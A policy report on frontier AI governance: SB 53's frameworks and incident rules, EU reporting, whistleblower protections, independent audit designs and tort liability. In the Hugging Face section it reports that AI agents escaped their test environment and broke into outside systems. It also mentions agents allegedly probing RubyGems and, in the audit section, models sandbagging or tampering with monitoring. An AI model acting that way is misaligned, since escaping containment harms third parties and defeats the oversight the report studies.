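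It may even give developers a reason to make their commitments vaguer. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gets more than 5% of the answers right on a certain bioweapons test, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" if the results look worrying. Both then release models that score 8%. The first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second probably hasn't broken its own. A lawyer advising either company on its next framework would recommend the vaguer wording.

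Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their frameworks, even about steps as serious as pausing development. Several companies measured their own risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Some of this flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but it leaves a court with little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

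A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can also rewrite it. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification, but doesn't require the justification to be sound. This is still an improvement, because companies could previously weaken a commitment without explaining the change. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's summary of the index in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

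Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The law may not require a company to keep promises that appear only in a voluntary policy, though false statements about those promises could still be illegal.

xAI's later conduct suggests that a more detailed outside standard can help. In the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses risk domains that include offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and xAI attributes them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign that code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. xAI made the change about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. California's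 requirements had not changed in the meantime.

Critics of SB 53 conclude that somebody other than the developer should write the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". California's government has since moved toward a similar position. In November 2026 it published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would then need the expertise it lacked when it chose to trust the companies, and under the recommendations independent testers would supply much of it.

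Ziosi and colleagues, whose report for the Carnegie Endowment appeared eight days earlier, are more patient. They regard SB 53 as a first step and say that much depends on California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks have to be, and how officials identify the incident reports that matter. These choices could shape the state's practice for years. They also want stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will make some of these choices, and another has joined Anthropic.

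The statute gives officials few ways to make developers write more detailed frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services, for example, has no explicit power to specify how precise a threshold must be. Unless the legislature changes that, the attorney general would have to argue in court that a vague framework doesn't comply.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident tested the reporting rules. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion, but didn't know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. Models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken in, though nobody had told them to.

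Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack days before the developer connected it to its own test. This is a problem for a law that relies on developers to discover and report their own failures. If Hugging Face had been less alert or had kept quiet, the public might have learned of the incident much later or not at all.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by four categories, and three of them require actual harm. A loss of control over a model counts only if it is "causing death or bodily injury", and the theft of model weights counts only if it has the same result. The third category requires the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that defines a catastrophic risk. Most people would probably call the serious breach at Hugging Face a critical safety incident, but nobody was hurt and the known financial loss was limited.

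The remaining category, for deceptive models, applies only if a model deceived its developer outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute's wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, whereas "this behavior" in the statute means deceiving the developer. But they doubt that the law's other conditions were met. The models may have used every means available to complete their task, without hiding anything. It's also hard to show that a break-in with no injuries materially raises the risk of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little.

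California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, so their laws would not have required a report either, had they been in force.

Somebody has to investigate to know whether a model was deceptive or whether the danger has grown. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a report is meant to start that investigation, but under these laws the developer has no duty to report until it has the answers. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether the conditions hold.

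Even a duty to report would not have revealed much. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, it would have had to report it by 5 August at the latest, and by then it had already told the public more than it would have had to put on the state's form. The missing details included whether there had been earlier warnings, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether the test environment was properly secured, and what would change before testing resumed. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask about such details after a serious event, because nobody can put every relevant question on a form in advance.

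Arnold and Llerena would also change what triggers a report. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that expose a failure of safety measures. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be required. Developers would therefore send many more reports, some about trivial events, to a state office that may not have the staff to read them. To limit this burden, Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports light and periodic. In severe cases, developers would send a quick notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since an unnecessary one-page report does far less harm than a missed warning.

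Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute because developers that disclose failures face headlines and awkward questions that silent ones avoid. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't prove they had none. By November the Governor of California was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, so the July case was not an isolated one.

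### Reporting in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, along with the measures taken in response. Serious incidents include death, injury and serious harm to property, and deception is not a criterion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office.

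Not everyone agrees that OpenAI had to file a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the company may have done more than it was required to. This matters because a company that files one report voluntarily can decline to file the next.

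OpenAI's later conduct is consistent with that worry. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. It did not file a formal incident report with the AI Office. It also had not reported an episode in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" rather narrowly. But if the agents did nothing harmful on RubyGems, OpenAI may have been right not to report that incident.

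An incident may also fall outside the Act because of its research exemption, which some lawyers think covers a company's testing, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If the exemption protects work on models before they go on the market, an incident involving only unreleased models would be the hardest to bring under the Act. Unreleased models are often a developer's most powerful, and it may run them with fewer safeguards during tests.

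Europe has an advantage over California when a developer's report is insufficient, because the EU's AI Office can demand more information, while SB 53 gives state officials no comparable power. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and in October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that it had sent its first formal requests for information. They concern security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The AI Office had first reviewed papers that the two companies volunteered and decided that it needed more.

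### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

A month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The reversal, also described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), fits the earlier point about companies that want shared rules. Disclosure had already brought OpenAI bad publicity. A law that made every rival disclose as well would do it little further harm, and would end its disadvantage against those that had kept quiet. The company may also have been alarmed by the incident.

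Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but didn't think the work was finished. In September he told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto the earlier, stricter bill. The state's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, but they still need to become law.

### Whistleblowers

Frameworks and incident reports are limited because the developer writes them. An employee may be the only person able to correct a false report or disclose an incident that the developer should have reported. But employees who speak up risk losing their jobs, and those who signed confidentiality agreements may also risk being sued.

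Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. California's general statute, for example, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the law. Tying protection to illegality makes sense because a court can compare the employee's report with the law. People can honestly disagree about whether something is too dangerous, and an employer would not want every such disagreement to end in court. The rule works tolerably well in an industry like aviation, which has detailed safety standards, but badly for frontier AI, where a company can take a grave risk without breaking any law. Before SB 53, an engineer who thought a model was likely to escape its test environment might have had no violation to report.

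SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects certain employees who report a violation of SB 53, or who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are lawful. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists. A company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

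The procedure favours the employee once a case gets to court. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher a month after she warned the attorney general. She has to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and, if she wins, make the company pay her lawyers.

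Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except any officer or director a report accuses. Sharing reports with the board could matter more than the lawsuits, because a board that has received a written warning can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

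California's special whistleblower protection covers few people. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes members of the safety team, but probably not contractors or a programmer on another team who discovers such a risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted. The word "illusion" is too strong for the safety staff who qualify, but fair enough for many of their colleagues.

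The danger must also meet the statute's definition of catastrophic. A researcher who warned that a badly secured test could let a model break into one other company might struggle to show that this could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. She would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had promised in its framework to secure such tests, because breaking the framework breaks the law. Her colleagues outside the safety team could then use the general statute too. A vague framework therefore leaves fewer violations for whistleblowers to report or prosecutors to pursue.

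The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would widen both definitions. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also let people report concerns to members of Congress and bar companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. A contract programmer who told a senator about an insecure test environment could have protection under the federal bill, but almost certainly has none under SB 53's special rules.

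## Independent audits, and who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor looks for problems, with a right to see documents and question staff, while a whistleblower has to come across a problem and then dare to report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which outside experts would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. By the paper's account, nobody was quite doing this at the end of 2025. Most outside testers had the same access to models as any customer, and a few had somewhat more.

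Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Under both, the developer hires the auditor. Much of the argument about audits is over whether to trust an auditor to criticise the company that hired it.

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless filters block the dangerous answers. Before the auditor checks this, the two agree on the audit's scope, meaning which models, risks and parts of the company the auditor will examine.

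An audit can be accurate but still mislead if its scope is badly chosen. The auditor might find that the company's main product is well protected and never learn of an internal model with fewer safeguards. The company might connect a tested model to a new tool a week after the tests. Or it might guard its public service carefully but leave the model weights exposed to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

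The auditor then needs access. She tests the model with its filters off, to learn what it could do if they failed, and again with them on while specialists try to get past them. She repeats a sample of the company's tests to check whether it reported only the favorable results. She also has to confirm that the model she tested is the one customers use. She must keep her test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. The model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and some ways of detecting this require access to its internal workings.

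Much of an auditor's work is reading release checklists and records of decisions, and interviewing the people who made those decisions, rather than examining the model. She might find that the safety team reported a worrying result that nobody on the release committee read. To protect trade secrets, the company can require her to work in its offices or on a monitored laptop.

The company sees the draft findings so that it can correct factual errors and put its objections on record. The final report should state what the auditor examined, how confident she is, what she concluded and why, and what the company ought to fix. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason.

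After an audit finds a problem, the company has to fix it, and somebody has to test the repair. Developers change their systems so often that even a good result can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

At the end of 2025, outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. Some faced low limits on how many questions they could ask, or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through the test.

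### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework is good enough to keep people safe (an adequacy assessment).

A company can pass a compliance audit and still be dangerous. If the company promises in its framework only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the auditor needs little more than meeting minutes showing that it discussed them. Compliance audits may also add to the pressure on companies to write vague frameworks, since each precise promise is another thing for the auditor to check.

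Compliance audits are still useful, because outsiders currently cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, and a compliance auditor can find out. The auditor can also work from a written text, whereas someone assessing whether safeguards are adequate has to supply their own standard. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced detailed criteria that the whole field accepts. Two honest and competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same safeguards.

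### How much confidence an audit gives

"Audited" can describe anything from three weeks of queries to years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these audits, with each level giving auditors more access than the one before.

| Level | Time | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
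| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off | Written statements and a small number of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to internal workings; samples of training and testing logs | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several teams | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training runs |
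| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed records of computing use | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

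At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but still assumes nobody is actively deceiving her. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company that lies, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a hostile government, such as one checking that a rival country's companies are complying with a treaty.

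Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They were less sure about the higher levels, which they thought might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

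Cost isn't a serious obstacle for a large developer. One very rough set of estimates is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. The same source estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had at most about 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20.

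### Illinois: an annual compliance audit

Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires compliance audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether it did, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The audit clause doesn't mention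 the separate section that requires incident reporting.

The law doesn't set a level of assurance either. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, without mentioning staff interviews or direct access to models. A cautious auditor would insist on both, but a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. If that reading held, an Illinois audit could involve less testing than an AAL-1 audit.

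The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials may ask to see the report, but their copy is also redacted. If the auditor finds deviations, the audit clause calls for recommendations but doesn't require the developer to follow them.

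### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require both kinds of review. The bill defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the bill's access clause is stronger because it also covers staff and systems.

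Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The assessment would include models that a company uses only internally.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would have to explain the IVO's tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would get faults corrected and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Detailed rules on conflicts of interest would come later, and would have to require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding.

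The bill also deems safeguards adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is more definite than anything in the Illinois law, but it could be a weak standard. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if spending another $100 million on safeguards would halve the danger. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which safety testers have no special knowledge of and the developer has an incentive to overstate.

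The deadlines after a bad finding are short. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the original report with a redacted copy. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

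A developer that refused access or failed to respond could owe up to $1 million a day. The penalty clause doesn't mention a developer that responds on time but declines to make the repair. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write the rules on when a repair is compulsory, and those rules don't yet exist.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, which are small compared with developers, would turn down the riskiest clients if one lawsuit could ruin them. The bill addresses this by making licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless IVO would therefore mainly risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if, for instance, the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO could keep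 its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make.

No developer would have to use an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. This delay is sensible given how few auditors there are, but if no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

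### Connecticut and California: a reward in court

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that developers can choose to join, running from October 2027 to March 2031. Applicants choose which harms they will check for, such as personal injury or loss of private data, and propose their own definitions of acceptable risk. The department has to judge these proposals with whatever money it has available. It may need technical help, since the same bill also gives it work on e-cigarette dealers and charity donation bins, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

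If someone sues over an injury or damaged property, a developer whose model passes can show the court its verification, as long as the IVO checked for that kind of harm. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Connecticut is stricter than the federal bill on that last point.

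The reward may be too small to attract many companies. American courts already often let defendants show that they followed industry standards, and the law doesn't specify how much weight a court should give a verification.

California's SB 813 would have let developers earn a shield from liability by meeting standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The bill failed in 2026. The shield would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but if the organisation had certified a dangerous model, people the model injured could have lost much of their claim against the developer.

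| Design | Question | Who hires | Role of government | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Did the developer comply? | Developer | Receives a redacted report | Publication; no express duty in the audit clause to correct |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Did it follow its framework? | Developer | Receives the report | Publication; no express duty in the audit clause to correct |
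| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Are the safeguards adequate? | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Licenses IVOs; can order extra assessments | Written response in 14 days, then the IVO's opinion |
| Connecticut pilot | Does the model meet the IVO's approved targets? | Developer, if it wants to | Approves up to five IVOs | No help in court if the developer ignores a required correction |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | Did the developer meet a private body's standards? | Developer, if it wants to | Accredits the private body | No liability shield unless it meets the standards |

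### The case for private regulators

Three of these designs draw on what Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what results it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and licenses private regulators. Developers must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the results, and the government can punish those that fail. Dean Ball, a policy writer who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, supports a version he calls "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from companies, turned it into model legislation.

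The case for private regulators, as the Institute for Law and AI explains it, is that legislators and agencies know less about AI systems than the companies that build them, and any rule they fix in advance will soon be out of date. A private regulator can revise its tests at any time. It can also pay more than a government department, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff. When Connecticut passed its pilot, Hadfield said the architecture was "no longer theoretical".

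Competition gives regulators a reason to offer whatever their customers want. A developer that wants to reassure a bank might want a strict verifier with a good reputation, but a developer that only has to satisfy the law will probably prefer a cheap and lenient one. The Institute for Law and AI regards this as the main flaw in all these schemes.

Suppose an IVO earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the work for five years, and knows that the developer will replace it if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault would lose it $5 million. Suppose also that all its clients together are worth $20 million over those years, and that it would lose them all if it lost its licence. The IVO can then expect to earn more by not reporting the fault if the chance of losing its licence for this is below 25%.

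Hadfield proposes that the government oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs) by monitoring results. That can work where failures are common enough to measure. But catastrophes are supposed to be rare, so a bad IVO can look like a good one for a long time. If an IVO approves a company that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is still an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. To revoke the IVO's licence before a catastrophe, the government would have to inspect its work, which requires some of the expertise the government was supposed not to need.

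### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to have an auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

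The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat about a fifth of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations,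 and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe the bonds are. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that Moody's and its rivals had little reason to displease the banks that brought them business. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A housing crash that few people predicted explains some of the downgrades, so the figure alone doesn't prove bias.

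An older episode better isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's was already charging issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's at first. After it too began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match.

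Even if someone other than the developer pays the auditor, the payer still has to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a game-theory model of regulatory markets to compare two schemes. In one, the government pays private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. This tends to defeat itself, because companies behave well when regulators are vigilant, which leaves no bounties to earn. The regulators then stop investing in good tests, and companies become reckless again. Under the other scheme, the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught. This gives regulators a reason to stay vigilant even when every company is behaving well.

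The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences resembles the second scheme, since an IVO keeps its business unless it misses a fault. But the scheme works only if someone is likely to discover the missed fault.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The Gujarat reforms would need some adjusting for AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, and everyone agrees on the limit. Repeating a whole AI audit could cost $1 million, and the second auditor might reach a different conclusion even if both auditors were honest. The trial also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

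**Random assignment** stops a developer from shopping for a friendly auditor or dropping a strict one. It was easy with hundreds of plants and many auditors, but with five leading developers and a handful of qualified organisations, the draw would be less random and might assign a specialist in AI deception to assess a problem in biology. A regulator could reduce this mismatch by choosing only the lead auditor at random and letting that person hire specialists. Even a draw among three organisations would prevent the developer from choosing its own auditor.

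Pooled pay removes the direct link between a developer's satisfaction and an auditor's income. This matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few clients. Financial auditors often start to worry about dependence on a client when it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor that earned equal fees from all five leading developers would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, but they don't yet recommend a particular alternative, citing limited evidence. A levy would cost little. Even $5 million a year is about 0.15% of what the smallest "very large" developer in the FRONTIER Act spends on AI.

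**Re-checks** are probably the most urgent remedy, because neither assignment nor pooled pay gives an auditor much reason to work hard. A checker could rerun a random tenth of the tests and read the interview notes behind a few important conclusions. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. In Gujarat re-checks were routine, so every auditor knew that somebody might repeat her readings. A small amendment would make them routine in the federal bill too. Brundage and colleagues also want a permanent body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

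The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its IVO. Having officials assign one instead would be a clear improvement, but they could misuse that power. An administration on good terms with one company could assign it a lenient verifier and its rival a hostile one. A random draw from a published list of licensed organisations would be harder to manipulate for or against a company.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. But the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board. Gujarat, however, later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

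An assigned auditor with a secure income could still go easy on a developer because she hopes to work there or already owns shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold such shares and require a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. They concede that a long wait could leave too few qualified people, since so many experts have worked for developers. The Institute for Law and AI would rather have insurers assess risk, since they would lose their own money if they were too lenient.

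## Liability for harm, and compulsory insurance

An insurer has a reason to check an AI developer's safety only if a court could make that developer pay for harm. Most of the rules that decide this belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Tort law is especially attractive for AI because nobody has to predict a danger and write a rule against it in advance. Judges worked out the main principles in cases about such things as barges, dynamite and faulty cars, and can apply them to a chatbot without waiting for a legislature. But the injured person has to prove a lot, and the company has to be able to pay.

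### What the injured person has to prove

If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, her family's most obvious claim against the developer is negligence. The family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her death, and that they suffered a loss.

American judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A precaution is due when

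B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. If a $2 million filter would prevent a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, P × L is $5 million, so a developer that does without the filter is negligent. If the filter costs $8 million, the developer isn't negligent, even if the accident happens.

The first difficulty in holding AI developers liable is establishing a duty, because courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. OpenAI relies on this reluctance in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker when the company had noticed signs of danger. After a school shooting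 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities. They say the shooter's account had already been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. If they win, a developer that monitors its users could take on duties that a less watchful rival avoids.

The formula for carelessness is also hard to apply, because nobody knows P, the chance of an accident. With a possible loss of $500 million, the formula requires the $2 million filter if P is above 0.4%. The developer's expert might testify that P was 0.1% and the family's expert that it was 2%, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. In medicine, a jury can consider what other competent doctors do, but frontier developers' safety frameworks differ so much that there is no settled practice to compare with.

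Causation may be even harder to prove. The family must show that the patient would more likely than not have survived if the developer had been careful. Suppose the attacker had a 10% chance of success without the model and a 15% chance with it. Out of every 15 attacks that succeed with the model, ten would have succeeded without it, so there is only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference. Every family in this position would lose, although the model caused a third of the deaths. A family could win only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

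The developer holds most of the evidence. A family that sues can demand test results, chat logs and internal warnings once a judge lets the case go ahead, but to get that far it needs a plausible account of what went wrong. Disclosure laws and audits help, since the family can compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it did. The threat of a suit could also make developers more guarded. A company might tell its engineers not to put their worries in writing, or avoid running a test whose result it would have to explain to a jury.

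Under product liability, the family must show that the product was defective, usually because of a bad design or a missing warning, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege both kinds of defect in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI. Its first four claims are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought once under strict product liability and once under negligence.

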